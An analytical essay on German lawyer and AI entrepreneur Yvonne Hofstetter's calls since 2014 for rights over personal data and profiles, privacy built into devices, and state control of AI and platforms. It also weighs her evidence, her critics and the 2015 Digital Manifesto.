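# Yvonne Hofstetter's calls for regulation of AI, data and digital platforms

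## Who is Yvonne Hofstetter, and what danger did she want the law to address?

Yvonne Hofstetter, born in 1966, is a German lawyer, essayist and software entrepreneur. Since 2014 she has argued in books, newspaper articles and lectures that the mass analysis of personal data by learning machines threatens freedom and democracy unless the law limits it. Her first two books became bestsellers, according to *Yvonne Hofstetter*, a profile by GESDA, a Geneva foundation for science and diplomacy. In 2018 she received the Theodor Heuss Award, a German prize, for her part in the debate about unregulated AI.

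Hofstetter studied law but has spent her working life in the software business. European Forum Alpbach's *Yvonne Hofstetter* lists management posts from 1999 onward, mostly in product management. Comma Press' author page *Yvonne Hofstetter* says that her employer EXE Technologies used AI to optimise the value chains of international companies, and that the Irish firm whose German branch she ran next specialised in algorithmic currency trading. A management buyout during the 2008–2009 financial crisis created Teramark Technologies, near Munich, which she led until 2019. Teramark built systems that used machine learning to analyse large volumes of data for government bodies and companies.

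The first of her three books, *Sie wissen alles* ("They Know Everything", 2014), is about intelligent machines that intrude on people's lives. In *Das Ende der Demokratie* ("The End of Democracy", 2016, paperback 2018), she imagines two scientists who train a learning machine to be a politician, and uses their experiment to ask whether machine intelligence and democracy can coexist. *Der unsichtbare Krieg* ("The Invisible War", 2019) is about conflict between states. According to *Digital technologies are shaking up peace*, a summary by the speakers' agency Expert Marketplace, its theme is that weaker powers and anonymous attackers can now strike technologically advanced countries.

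Her case is easiest to follow in a short lecture she gave in the Bavarian parliament on 11 November 2014, with former federal justice minister Sabine Leutheusser-Schnarrenberger as her discussion partner. The organisers printed the talk and parts of the discussion as Hofstetter's *Die Macht der Algorithmen* ("The Power of Algorithms", 2015).

Hofstetter openly sold AI systems in the same years in which she warned about them. The German broadcaster DW's *Yvonne Hofstetter* (2014) introduced her as a "self-declared artificial intelligence evangelist". Through her work she knew what customers ordered and what the systems could do, which an outside critic would not, though she knew it as a manager rather than a researcher. Much of what she told the parliament concerned other people's businesses, such as American credit scorers and high-frequency traders, which she knew about only from what she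 had read or heard.

She also had an interest in the outcome. In the lecture she complained that her firm's projects all came from abroad, and in the discussion afterwards she mentioned a strategy paper on a new digital infrastructure that she and others planned to give the federal government within two weeks. If the government had followed such advice, companies like Teramark might well have won the contracts. This is a reason to check her figures, though it does not make her warning wrong.

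### From the radar aircraft to the credit score

Hofstetter told her audience that Big Data was a marketing term for something the military had long possessed. Her example was the AWACS, a radar aircraft that watches airspace. It first collects data with a radar, which sends out beams and detects the echoes, and a passive sensor, which picks up radiation from elsewhere. The system also takes in civil flight plans on paper and reports from intelligence officers, so the data do not naturally fit together. Computers and operators then merge them into a real-time picture of which aircraft are in the air, whether they are civil or military, and whether they are friendly or hostile. She called the last step the control strategy. If the picture shows a Russian Sukhoi over Latvia, someone or something must decide, under uncertainty, whether to shoot it down or let it go.

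Technologists call the whole chain multisensor data fusion. Hofstetter summarised it in a formula she asked her listeners to remember: collect data, analyse the situation, compute a control strategy and, where possible, have the machine carry it out.

Hofstetter said this method spread beyond the armed forces in two waves. The first began after 1989, when the European defence industry shrank and reorganised, and much of it merged into a single group, EADS, in 2000. Physicists who had built data fusion systems for the military left and built them for the stock exchanges. The second wave was under way as she spoke and was aimed at consumers. She said industry had already solved the first step, collecting data, because storage had become so small that companies could record the life of every human being for centuries. Industry was working hard on the second step, and the situation would become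 critical with the third.

In data protection law, profiling means the automated use of personal data to assess or predict something about a person, such as creditworthiness, health or behaviour. It corresponds to the picture of the situation in this scheme. An automated decision is one that a machine makes about a person without meaningful human involvement, and it belongs to the control step. A lender that computes a score from an applicant's online behaviour is profiling. If its software then refuses the loan without an employee looking at the case, the refusal is an automated decision.

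Most of Hofstetter's examples were about profiling. She said the American data broker Acxiom had compiled dossiers on 700 million people, and that lenders drew conclusions from how long and at what time of night someone telephoned, because long calls might point to depression. She also said that anyone who often pressed the delete key while filling in an online form was "perhaps" less educated and would "probably" find it harder to get credit. She gave no source for this last example, and a few minutes later she dropped the hedges and said that a keystroke determined whether people got health insurance or a loan. It was plausible in 2014 that lenders were moving in this direction, but she offered little evidence for how far they had already gone.

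Her stronger example came from her own team's work. Some fifteen years earlier, the team had built a network analysis for the Bavarian state criminal police, who suspected that the drug trade was moving from one city to another. The system combined data from many police stations and indicated that the trade was instead moving between ethnic groups. If the record that two people had once been in prison together expired and had to be erased, the authorities needed to decide whether they also had to erase the conclusion, drawn partly from that record, that one of the two was a figure behind the trade. They decided that they did, and the deletion system became larger and more expensive than the analysis. Hofstetter said that banks were now running the same kind of analysis on Facebook data and that nobody there was talking about deletion. Her example also shows that a profile is harder to govern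 than a file because it contains statements about a person that the person never supplied.

The danger of the third step is that someone acts on the picture, and the person in it may have nobody to argue with. Hofstetter gave the example of Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US central bank. A lender had just turned down his application to refinance his house because he no longer had a steady job. She remarked that Bernanke would know whom to call at which bank, but asked whom everyone else could call. She also worried about a subtler loss of control. In finance, machines had for ten years been giving traders instructions on what to buy and at what price, or placing the orders directly. Traders who had worked with such a system never wanted to trade without it again, even if they knew their market thoroughly. She found that frightening, while conceding that the machine often made the better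 decision under uncertainty.

Her later career has stayed close to that third step. In 2020 she co-founded 21strategies, whose AI, in the words of the defence electronics company Hensoldt, serves decision-making "in complex, uncertain situations and at machine speed". Hensoldt joined a financing round of the firm in January 2023, according to EDR Magazine's *HENSOLDT and 21strategies collaborate on next-generation artificial intelligence for defence systems* (2023). She has also represented Germany on NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board since 2023, according to Rise of AI's *Prof. Yvonne Hofstetter*. In November 2026, 21strategies was presenting AI for military tactics in Berlin alongside Hensoldt and Rheinmetall's electronics arm, according to hartpunkt's *Forschungsprojekt GhostPlay zeigt Vorteile bei KI-gestützter Taktikentwicklung* (2026). This work fits better with a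 narrower reading of her warning, in which the danger is private companies using such systems on citizens without rules rather than the systems themselves, though a critic can call it inconsistent.

### The stock exchange as a blueprint

Hofstetter called the financial wave, which had already run its course, a blueprint for what could follow in the consumer wave. Her main example was high-frequency trading, in which programs exploit tiny differences between the prices of the same share on different exchanges, within thousandths or millionths of a second. She said such programs could get caught up in one another or contain mistakes, and that some traders used them deliberately to manipulate prices. The result was the flash crash, a sudden collapse in a price that often reverses moments later. She cited an American team's count of 18,500 flash crashes since 2006 and said algorithms did 80 per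 cent of trading on the electronic exchanges in the United States.

The first figure evidently comes from *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (Johnson, Zhao and colleagues, 2012), which reported 18,520 events in US share prices between 2006 and 2011. Each event was a run of at least ten consecutive price moves in the same direction, totalling more than 0.8 per cent, in under 1.5 seconds. The total included upward spikes and crashes in about equal numbers, so Hofstetter's figure for crashes was roughly double what the study supports. The events were also much smaller than the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, which she mentioned alongside them and which disrupted the whole market for minutes.

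Johnson and colleagues proposed a model of the causes that fits her account. Each trader, human or machine, sees the last *m* price movements and picks from a pool of 2^(*m*+1) distinct strategies. Very fast programs have to be simple and use little memory, so *m* is small. When there are fewer strategies than traders, many traders unknowingly follow the same one and push the price in the same direction together.

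Later work makes this less certain. In *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025) examined 100 heavily traded US shares in each of two years and counted 526 such events in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. About a third of the 2021 total fell on a single day in January, during a short squeeze. They think the most likely trigger is a brief shortage of liquidity, in which traders cancel their standing orders, a gap opens in the order book, and the next purchase or sale makes the price jump across it. Humans can cause that as easily as programs can. The events are real and were still happening in 2021, but Hofstetter presented a disputed cause as settled.

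Her 80 per cent is harder to test. Henrichs and colleagues cite 92 per cent of US stock volume for 2019 but give no figure for 2014, so hers is believable but unconfirmed. The 92 per cent covers all algorithmic trading, of which high-frequency trading is only a part.

Hofstetter's case depends less on either number than on her inference that a harmful practice can survive full public knowledge of the harm if the platform's owner earns money from it. Everyone knew that high-frequency trading led to market failure, she argued, yet it kept spreading, and exchanges as far away as Asia were opening up to it. It was part of the exchanges' business model, and both exchanges and traders had strong lobbies, with the traders' lobby also active in Brussels. Savers paid through small losses in their pension funds that they never noticed. She said that surveillance was likewise the business model of Big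 Data, and that the people being watched were the goods rather than the customers. She therefore considered it pointless to wait for the market to correct itself.

Her argument about incentives holds up fairly well, and it would still hold without half her crash figures. But she gave no estimate of what savers lose, so the size of the harm is unclear. By her own account, a regulation also set off the turn to high-speed trading. Her precedent therefore supports the view that the market will not repair the damage, but it also shows lawmakers helping to cause it.

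### Why human dignity

Hofstetter argued that the law should step in even though many people willingly hand over their data and like what they get in return. She based her argument on Article 1 of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, which declares human dignity inviolable. She thought the article reflected a Christian and Kantian idea of the human being, from which she concluded that people are more than machines. Dignity, in her view, was the root of all the freedoms at stake, of which privacy was only one. In the preface to *Das Ende der Demokratie*, she warned that a human being could sink to the level of an easily manipulated number.

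She contrasted this with the United States, where, she said, constitutional thinking starts from liberty and business thinking from profit. In her account, American devices listened in on their owners because their makers maximised profit alone, whereas the German social market economy also weighed the rights of others. This is a crude sketch of two legal cultures, especially her summary of American pragmatism as the doctrine that whatever succeeds financially is good. But she needed only the more modest claim that products designed under one set of rules can conflict with the constitutional order of the country that imports them.

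Informational self-determination applies the principle of dignity to data by giving each person the right to decide on the disclosure and use of their own personal data. Leutheusser-Schnarrenberger told the audience that the Constitutional Court recognised this right in 1983, after citizens brought constitutional complaints against a national census. They feared, among other things, that the state would permanently register them under a personal number. She added that the census questions would make people laugh today.

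That history complicates Hofstetter's argument, because the right began as a defence against the state and she was mainly worried about companies. In her experience, public authorities had so far taken data protection quite seriously. Power was now moving to whoever held both the personal data and the learning machines to exploit them. In 2014 that meant firms like Google, which had bought three machine-learning companies that year, as well as makers of robots, drones and satellites. Leutheusser-Schnarrenberger linked the right to Hofstetter's concern by saying that fundamental rights also apply between citizens and companies, and that lawmakers have to build on that.

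Two years later, Hofstetter saw a threat to the political order as well as to the individual. She was more concerned with what would happen to free societies once networked AI fell into the hands of people who hold power over others than with whether machines would outgrow humanity. Speculation about the latter was in fashion, she wrote in the 2016 preface, and the book's own prologue, set in 2101, includes some.

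Markus Blume, a member of the Bavarian parliament for the governing CSU, called parts of the lecture almost dangerous. He said that frightened people would avoid the technology, and that Germany had already seen the results in a social network that met every data protection requirement and went bankrupt, and in a health card that was useless because it was allowed to store almost nothing. He contrasted these with the Bavarian blood donation service, which had compared tens of thousands of donors' blood values over the years, with their consent, and could now detect signs of type 2 diabetes much earlier. Hofstetter replied that they largely agreed. She said she wanted better technology, not less, and was more alarmed than a layman because she knew what Google could build with the parts it had bought.

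## What rights over personal data and profiles did she demand?

In June 2013, more than a year before she spoke in the Bavarian parliament, Hofstetter still left it to individuals to protect their own data. In her newspaper essay *Ein totalitäres System* ("A Totalitarian System", 2013), she told readers to withhold their data and to resist anyone who recorded or traded it, including registration offices and tax authorities. She also explained why few people would manage this. Nobody wants to do business with those who refuse, she wrote, and people without a Facebook profile have worse chances of finding work. She gave no source for the claim about jobs.

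By November 2014, Hofstetter was calling for regulation of the "second machine revolution" that would give people three rights: to receive something in return for their data, to control their data, and to stay out of digital life, or take only a limited part in it, without penalty. She called the third right negative freedom.

### Payment for data

Hofstetter argued for payment by comparing the data economy with the first industrial revolution, when people took part in the economy through their labour. Nobody regulated the factories, so there was child labour, workers lived in unhygienic conditions, and it soon became clear that they would get no share of the new wealth. Now, she said, people take part through their personal data, which is new in human history. Their data made Google, Facebook, Apple and Amazon rich, and all they get in return is somewhere to post pictures for free. She asked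 why we are not the oil sheikhs if data are the oil of the twenty-first century.

Her premise about the companies is sound. *Big Social Data* (Ferdinand and Kind, 2018) likewise describes the business models of Google and Facebook as resting essentially on collecting user data and using it commercially. As a remedy, she suggested micropayments, very small sums that a company would owe people for using their data. She said that Jaron Lanier, a Silicon Valley technologist and critic who had received the Peace Prize of the German Book Trade, wanted the same thing for different reasons. She did not say who would set the price or which uses would trigger a payment.

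The comparison with factory workers fits bargaining power, since a single user has as little against Google as a single weaver had against a mill, but it fits less well for setting a wage. Initiative D21, a German digital policy network, points out that the value of data comes from the information derived from them, and argues that whoever does this processing creates value and so has a claim to authority over the results. A loan applicant's use of the delete key is worth almost nothing until a lender compares it with the habits of thousands of borrowers whose repayment history it knows. There is no obvious way to divide the value of that comparison among the people whose data it uses.

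*Zahlen mit Daten* (Richter, 2022) describes an everyday exchange in which users already receive a free service for permission to use their data. Hofstetter's complaint is therefore that the exchange is unfair, which is harder to prove than that users receive nothing.

Profiling would slow somewhat if companies had to pay for each item of personal data, because they would have a reason to collect only what they could use. But payment would also give people a reason to hand over more. The most revealing data would probably fetch the highest price, and people short of money would be the first to sell.

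The best argument against Hofstetter comes from her own lecture. She criticised younger journalists who said they would simply set up a Facebook profile to get cheaper health insurance, and drivers who fit a telematics box, which reports how they drive, to get a cheaper tariff. She warned that the day of reckoning would come later. But these discounts are payment for data, which she had just demanded. By her own reasoning, payment rewards profiling more than it limits it, unless a separate rule forbids some uses regardless of payment.

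There is also an objection of principle to data ownership. In a discussion at the Universität Wien about who owns data, Anke Obendiek welcomed that the law does not let people own data the way they own a table. She said such a right would push the debate towards economics, when data protection and private life are fundamental rights in Europe. Hofstetter is badly placed to answer this, because she based her case on human dignity and complained that Big Data treats people as goods, which micropayments would still do.

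Another of Hofstetter's proposals suits the aim better. *Eine stille Revolution*, Rabe's Süddeutsche Zeitung article from the 2016 Frankfurt Book Fair, lists an end to the free-of-charge economy among the proposals in Hofstetter's second book. Money would then flow the other way, from users to services, and services funded by fees have less need to make money from profiles.

### Control, and what the police had to delete

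Hofstetter wanted people to control their data partly for political reasons. She said that people normally decide how they appear in public and then withdraw into a private sphere, where they can behave differently and try things out. In her view, a democracy needs the variety this produces, and people lose this protected private sphere if they no longer know where their data go.

In *Digitale Revolution, gesellschaftlicher Umbruch*, Hofstetter (2017) set out this right in more detail than she had in 2014. She argued that anyone who uses personal data for a business should have to disclose what they intend to do with the data, where and for how long they store them, what conclusions they draw, and whether and to whom they sell them on. The duty to disclose conclusions matters most for profiling. Without it, a bank could list every fact it holds about an applicant without revealing that it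 had judged her a bad risk and would decide her case on that basis.

Her examples of such conclusions, the delete key and the late-night phone calls, are anecdotes, and she named no lender that used either. She also endorsed the slogan that all data are credit data, which she attributed to the founder of ZestFinance, a company that sold scores of this kind and so had a commercial interest in the claim. Her story about Ben Bernanke can be explained without Big Data, since a bank could have turned him down on his employment status alone.

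Independent reporting broadly supports this. Meister's article *Willst du einen Kredit*, on the German site netzpolitik.org, cites a CNN report that the lender Lenddo checked whether an applicant's Facebook friends had repaid Lenddo loans late, and gave this more weight if the applicant was often in touch with them. Kreditech, in Hamburg, evaluated up to 8,000 pieces of data per applicant, including data from Facebook, eBay and Amazon accounts. The credit bureau Schufa had also planned to collect Facebook data, but dropped the project after a public outcry. These cases show that some lenders were judging people by things most applicants would never have thought of as financial, though they don't show that anyone was ever refused a loan because of a keystroke.

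The data protection authority LfDI Baden-Württemberg (2021) calls scoring a business model that the law approves of, because it protects consumers from taking on too much debt and lenders from losses, though it warns that a bad score can seriously damage someone's prospects. Hofstetter said little about scoring's benefits. A lender that knows nothing about its applicants may refuse more of them or charge everyone more.

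The way scoring works also limits what a right of control can do. Schule des Hörens und Sehens' *Wie funktioniert Scoring* explains that a score of 95 per cent means that 95 out of 100 customers in the same comparison group met their obligations. Because the score describes a group but is applied to one member, someone can correct every entry in her own file and still score badly because of what people who resemble her have done. Mühlhoff (2019) makes a related point about online tracking in *Big Data Is Watching You*: users hand over the data voluntarily, and much of it does not count as personal, but combined it yields detailed profiles.

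A right of control over data can create a lot of work, as in the Bavarian police system, where erasing a spent conviction also meant erasing the conclusions drawn from it. Suppose the system held three records about a man: a shared prison term, a phone contact and a witness statement. From these it inferred that he was behind a drug ring, and from that inference it drew another about his brother. When the prison record expires, someone has to find the first inference, check whether the two remaining records still support it, and then recheck the inference about the brother. This is possible only if the system has recorded what each conclusion was based on.

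That bookkeeping grows quickly because a network analysis looks for links between records, and 1,000 records can form almost 500,000 pairs. Hofstetter gave no figures, but numbers like these make it plausible that deletion cost more than the analysis.

A company that keeps everything and never records where its conclusions came from will therefore have difficulty if it must later delete a customer's data. She gave the example of eBay, which on its eighteenth birthday still had all its data from the beginning. Such a company can easily erase the original entries, but it will not know which scores, categories and forecasts depended on them, and may have to discard or recalculate them all. Deletion is even harder with learning systems, because what they take from a record is spread through the whole model. Hofstetter had already written in 2013 that learning algorithms do not forget and can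 pass their memory on to the next generation. Recording the origin of each conclusion from the start takes less work than tracing it later, and not drawing the conclusion takes even less.

The police knew when to delete a conviction because the law gives it an expiry date, but private companies have no such date for a purchase or a "like". Unless the law sets a time limit, somebody has to ask for the data to be deleted, and they can only do that if they know the profile exists.

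Even then, they may not succeed. Max Schrems, the Austrian privacy campaigner, told the German parliament in 2024 that authorities and courts lacked skilled staff, and that his organisation noyb regularly found that they misunderstood simple facts. Secretly recording a conversation is a crime in Germany, but Hofstetter asked how anyone would enforce that law if half the country wanted to wear Google's camera glasses. A right to control one's data works best against a company one has dealt with, but she expected more and more data to come from sensors that people had never agreed to.

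### Staying out without a penalty

Hofstetter supports her case for negative freedom largely with one story. A colleague who had changed jobs and gone to the United States needed health insurance. He came from the military field, where people deliberately leave few traces online. The insurer asked for his Facebook profile, then for anything similar, and when he had neither, it added 15 per cent to his premium. Hofstetter thinks the insurer assumed that someone who cannot be found online has something to hide or lives more dangerously.

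She did not name the insurer or say when this happened. By 2017 she was presenting the story as a general fact, writing that anyone in the United States who wanted health insurance and had no Facebook profile or comparable online presence paid 15 per cent more. That is wrong, because since 2014 the Affordable Care Act has allowed insurers that sell to individuals and small firms to vary premiums only by age, place, family size and tobacco use. The colleague's experience may still be genuine, perhaps from an earlier year.

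Her underlying worry about insurance is more solid. If an insurer gives discounts to people whose data look good, those people leave the common pool, and the average risk and premium of everyone else go up. More people then have a reason to reveal their data, until withholding it looks like a bad sign. Hofstetter pointed to American health insurers, which had for years preferred low-risk customers, and said that society later had to pay to bring the others back into medical care.

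For its report *Verbrauchergerechtes Scoring*, the German government's consumer advisory council (SVRV) questioned 75 companies and health insurers about scoring in credit, car insurance and health. Car and health insurers usually use scoring to give rewards, such as a refund for careful driving or a bonus for healthy habits. Presenting it as a reward makes little difference to someone who refuses to be scored. If the premium is €100 with a profile and €115 without, that person pays €115 whether the insurer describes the €15 difference as a surcharge for refusing or as a 13 per cent discount for everyone else.

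Her right to payment also conflicts with negative freedom, because people who withhold their data miss out on whatever a company pays others for theirs. Hofstetter never addressed this conflict. The two rights can coexist only if the law separates them, for example by allowing payment for data in general but forbidding insurers, lenders and employers to offer people worse terms because they have no profile.

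Even a rule that protects people who withhold data from discrimination needs limits. Few people would call it discrimination if a bank refused a loan to an applicant who would not show proof of income. In the discussion after the lecture, Sabine Leutheusser-Schnarrenberger brought up eCall, the EU's planned emergency system that automatically reports a car crash with a small, fixed set of data. People had long debated whether drivers should be able to switch it off. Hofstetter called digital abstinence the democratic alternative to digital participation, but did not say which services may require data because they cannot work without it.

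DW's *Digital World* (2014) lists "None" under social media for her, and she told Rabe she used an old phone that could only make calls and send texts, avoided search engines where she could and connected no household appliances to the internet. She advised others to put up with a little more inconvenience too until the law changed.

### Protection built into the device

Hofstetter also wanted privacy built into technology, so that people would not have to claim a right to it. She told technologists that devices did not have to spy on their owners, and that people could have mobile phones that did not reveal their location and email that nobody else read. This is only partly achievable for phones, because the network needs a phone's approximate location to connect a call, even though apps do not need it.

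Her general principle was to build data protection into devices from the start, and she said the Fraunhofer research institutes already had ideas for doing this. Her most concrete example was a smart heating system, which measures who is moving about in which room and how humid the bedroom is, and sends the readings to the manufacturer. German companies had come to her because they wanted intelligent heating without this surveillance. She told them to make a smarter sensor that would process the readings itself and send out only a control signal, such as an instruction to open a valve.

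This is the strongest of her proposals. The manufacturer cannot build a profile from readings it never receives, and nobody has to read a privacy notice, ask for a copy of their data or go to court. The control signal still reveals something, since heating that comes on at six every morning suggests when somebody gets up, but it reveals far less than a record of movements. The approach does not suit products such as loans and insurance, where the company itself wants to know about the customer.

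She also proposed software agents that would surround a person like a protective layer and control which data went where. A year earlier, in the 2013 essay, she had described agents much more darkly. Delivery lorries in French cities were to carry agents that bid against each other for parcels according to distance, cost, traffic and load, while the driver just followed the route and became part of the machine. The technology is the same in both cases, but it matters whose goal the agent pursues. An agent that monitors everything a person sends would itself hold a very complete profile of that person, and it could do nothing about a stranger's camera glasses. If it did its job well, its owner would look to an insurer much like the colleague without a Facebook profile, so the technical remedy needs the legal one as well.

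### Blume's objection

Markus Blume was criticizing this kind of design when he complained that strict data protection had ruined useful technology. His examples included the social network StudiVZ, the health card and digital electricity meters. He said many European countries had installed the meters, while Germany had set the highest data protection requirements and made them so complicated and expensive that they did not yet exist there. Meanwhile, he said, people were showing what they preferred by storing their heartbeat on their devices and sending it to America. He concluded that fear was a bad basis for decisions, especially in politics.

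StudiVZ is the weakest of his three cases. It was losing users to Facebook, which was far larger, and its operator filed for insolvency only in 2017, three years after he called it bankrupt. The health card's limits may be a fault in the rules, but they are weak evidence about a card with better protection built in. The meter is a real problem for Hofstetter, because its engineers had been asked to do more or less what she recommended, and by his account the result was a product that nobody could buy.

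Hofstetter replied with the heating example and did not discuss the meter. She conceded that her version would cost more, since current devices used cheap standard components with back doors for hackers. She hoped that Europe could gain a technical lead by doing better. Germany, she argued, had come late to the first industrial revolution, skipped the looms and gone straight to coal and steel. Europe should likewise build an "answer machine" instead of another search engine. Thomas Petri, Bavaria's data protection commissioner, found this wish strange because she also wanted people to decide for themselves.

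She was right that people often don't have to choose between data protection and technology. Blume's favourite example, the blood donation service, worked with the donors' consent. Ulrich Kelber, then Germany's federal data protection commissioner, took much the same view in 2024. He told the German parliament that modern technology contributes greatly to the lawful use of personal data, and that developers must think about protection while designing an application. But her answer leaves open who pays the extra cost. If buyers choose the cheaper device, as she said they did, then the better one needs either a subsidy or a law that binds every manufacturer.

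Blume was right about her tone. She presented one colleague's insurance premium as the rule for a whole country, which makes it easy for opponents to dismiss the rest of what she says. Still, alarm is sometimes useful in politics, and an outcry made Schufa give up its Facebook plans. The argument continues. In February 2026 heise online's *Data protection protects the weaker against powerful actors* described data protection as under political pressure. The authority in North Rhine-Westphalia had received more than 18,000 submissions in 2025, almost 45 per cent more than the year before.

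## How did she want governments to control AI and platforms?

In her 2014 lecture, Hofstetter called digital systems "systemrelevant", a word Germans knew from the financial crisis, when it described banks whose collapse would drag down the rest of the economy. She concluded that politicians had a duty to make this infrastructure "grundrechtsicher", so that it protects fundamental rights.

The comparison implies that users should not be responsible for testing digital systems. Nobody expects drivers to test a bridge before they cross it, because an authority sets the load limit and sends inspectors. In *Das Ende der Demokratie*, Hofstetter cited survey figures showing that 56 per cent of Germans could not say what digitalisation was and 92 per cent had never heard of Big Data. People can dislike surveillance without knowing these terms, but the figures suggest that users could not inspect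 a system such as a credit model themselves.

She did not say which systems count. A payment network clearly does, because much else stops when it fails. A photo-sharing service would not meet that test, although it may hold more intimate data. Banks were a danger because they might break down, but the systems she feared do harm while working as designed. The state would therefore need to consider what a system does to people as well as how many depend on it.

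### Build or regulate?

Hofstetter also wanted Europe to become technologically autonomous, because rules alone would leave it dependent on American devices and know-how. She said that two of the three machine-learning companies Google bought in 2014 had German co-founders or backers, and that professors were asking Teramark to hire their graduates because they knew of no other high-tech employer in Germany. Some of the young people who left for the United States wanted looser data protection rules. She told them to be more inventive, since machine learning could also run ports, direct containers and cut delivery traffic without monitoring people.

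Money was the larger obstacle. She described a Bundestag advisory board meeting on the IT security budget, where participants argued over €100 million spread over five years, while Google spent 8 billion a year on research and development. She admitted that the infrastructure she and others were planning would need a public subsidy and would face competitors with billions in cash.

Thomas Petri, the data protection commissioner, thought anything like a German or European Google would cost too much. He cited a European Commission estimate that Europe would have to spend between €500 billion and €1 trillion to catch up with the United States, or roughly €1,000 to €2,000 for every inhabitant of the EU. He preferred to influence the market through a single European standard of protection and to build on existing strengths such as networked manufacturing. He also wanted data protection authorities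 to have powers to punish like those of competition authorities. He said the Americans judged companies by American standards and imposed heavy penalties, and he saw no reason why Europeans should not do the same.

Hofstetter and Petri disagreed less than it seems. Hofstetter said that Europe absolutely needed the common data protection law then under negotiation, partly because 28 national laws were hampering European firms. Petri had estimated the cost of a general race with the United States, a much bigger undertaking than the single protected infrastructure Hofstetter proposed. Hofstetter never gave a cost for her proposal.

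Hofstetter and Petri still disagreed about whether rules are enough when nearly all the suppliers are foreign, and some of Petri's own evidence weakened his case. An unofficial draft of the European data protection reform leaked in December 2011. By the time the Commission presented the official version on 25 January 2012, he said, pressure from American firms such as Google and Facebook had changed it considerably, and the age limit for special protection of minors had dropped to the American level. Hofstetter similarly said that Uber had raised 1.2 billion in new capital and wanted to press European politicians to change their laws. Such lobbying is a reason to have an alternative supplier. Still, Petri's plan was better for the short term, because a standard costs the state little and covers every company at once, while a subsidised infrastructure protects only those who switch to it.

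### The Digital Manifesto

Hofstetter made her next demands in the Digital Manifesto of November 2015, which she wrote with eight academics, including the social scientist Dirk Helbing, the economist Bruno Frey and the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer. Its passages on complex systems are closer to Helbing's research than to anything in her lecture.

In *Digitale Demokratie statt Datendiktatur* ("Digital Democracy Instead of Data Dictatorship"), a reprint of the manifesto, Helbing, Frey and colleagues (2017) warned above all against big nudging. Nudging means steering people's choices by changing how options are presented, without forbidding any, as when a canteen puts fruit at eye level. Big nudging uses mass personal data to give each person the prompt most likely to work on them. The nine co-authors thought that online recommendations already fitted so well that people mistook the resulting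 decisions for their own. A government with the same tools could push citizens towards healthier or greener behaviour without asking them.

Their first objection was that nobody knows the right goal in advance. For example, fitness bracelets might reduce heart disease but increase hip operations. They also cited the swine flu epidemic of 2009, when governments urged everyone to get vaccinated and some of those vaccinated developed narcolepsy, a sleep disorder. They wrote that it was lucky more people had not taken the vaccine. This is a poor example because the link mainly concerned one vaccine, Pandemrix, with about one extra case in tens of thousands of doses among children, and the nine did not weigh these cases against the illness and deaths that vaccination prevented.

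Their better argument was that a crowd's judgment depends on its members' independence. When many people estimate something separately, their errors partly cancel out, which gives the crowd an advantage over a single expert. If one algorithm gives them all the same hint, they err in the same direction and lose that advantage. The nine called it collective intelligence and thought democracy depends on it.

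The nine's third worry was that someone else would seize the tool. Criminals might hack it, and whoever controlled it could win elections by nudging undecided voters, especially in Europe, where a single search engine had about 90 per cent of the market. The nine also claimed that nobody knows how to use the technique properly, but the two claims can be reconciled because winning an election takes much less than running a society. Suppose that 20 voters in 100 are undecided and would split evenly. A nudge that moves only two of them from one candidate to the other produces a lead of four points. However, the nine gave no evidence that nudging can shift even this many votes. In a 2012 experiment, Facebook altered the newsfeeds of about 689,000 users to see whether their mood would change, and the effect was tiny.

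Hofstetter accepted some uses of data to guide behaviour. In *Das Ende der Demokratie*, she described researchers who fly into hurricanes and drop sensors near the eye. Their forecasts steer what people on the American coast do, which she thought was for those people's own good. A storm warning is public, gives everyone the same reasons and leaves the decision to them, whereas a personalised prompt can work without the person ever knowing it was there. She objected to global steering from above because consumers are also citizens with rights.

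In the manifesto, Helbing and colleagues also warned about citizen scores. They cited reports that China would give every citizen a points account, which would determine loan terms, access to some jobs and permission to travel to Europe. Web browsing and friends' behaviour would affect the total. They objected that everyone would police their acquaintances, that small mistakes would bring penalties, and that a single scale would leave no room for different ideas of a good life. They thought the West was on a similar path with its credit scoring. The objections are sound, and lenders outside China had already judged applicants by their Facebook friends. But the forecast was too simple, because China went on to run blacklists, local pilot schemes and commercial scores, but no single national score for each citizen.

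Readers should have been wary of some of the manifesto's figures. The nine specialists who wrote it predicted that within about ten years the world's data would double every twelve hours. At that rate, a single byte would grow into more bytes than there are atoms in the observable universe in under five months. The error does not weaken the case for regulation, but it shows that the specialists could be imprecise when they wanted to convey urgency.

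### Ten principles and a mailbox

The manifesto closed with ten principles. Four concern the information people receive and their power over it: informational self-determination and participation, more transparency, less distorted and polluted information, and filters that users control. Three concern how systems are built, calling for decentralised functions, technical systems that work together, and digital assistants and coordination tools. The other three are social and economic diversity, collective intelligence, and "digital enlightenment", meaning that citizens can judge digital technology for themselves.

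In a companion text, *Eine Strategie für das digitale Zeitalter* ("A Strategy for the Digital Age"), Helbing, Frey and colleagues (2017) turned some of these into measures. They proposed that people have a right to a copy of all personal data collected about them. The collector would have to send the copy automatically, in a standard format, to a personal data mailbox, where the person would decide who may use which information, for what purpose and for how long. Unauthorised use would be a punishable offence.

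The mailbox would show people which data exist about them, but it would also leave them with many decisions to make. Hofstetter had told the Bavarian parliament that 40 other institutions listen in when someone shops at Zalando, an online fashion retailer. A customer of 25 such shops would face 1,000 permissions. The nine themselves thought it absurd to treat one click on a hundred pages of terms as informed consent, and consent given through a thousand clicks would hardly be better informed. Digital assistants could make the routine decisions, though the state would then have to regulate the assistants as well. A copy of the collected data would also leave out the conclusions a company had drawn from them, which Hofstetter demanded separately in 2017.

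Letting users choose their own filters is a better idea. Platforms would have to let people select and adjust the algorithm that ranks their search results or recommendations, so that one reader could sort the news by date and another could favour unfamiliar sources. No authority would need to decide what is true. The weakness is that most people keep the default setting, so the law would have to cover the default too.

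Helbing and colleagues also wanted leading scientific institutions to act as trustees for data and algorithms that escape democratic control. Citizens would get efficient complaint procedures backed by sanctions, and everyone with access to sensitive systems would accept a code of honour, a kind of Hippocratic oath for IT experts. The nine co-authors did not say who would appoint the trustees, whether the trustees could order changes to an algorithm, or what would happen if a university took research money from a company it was checking.

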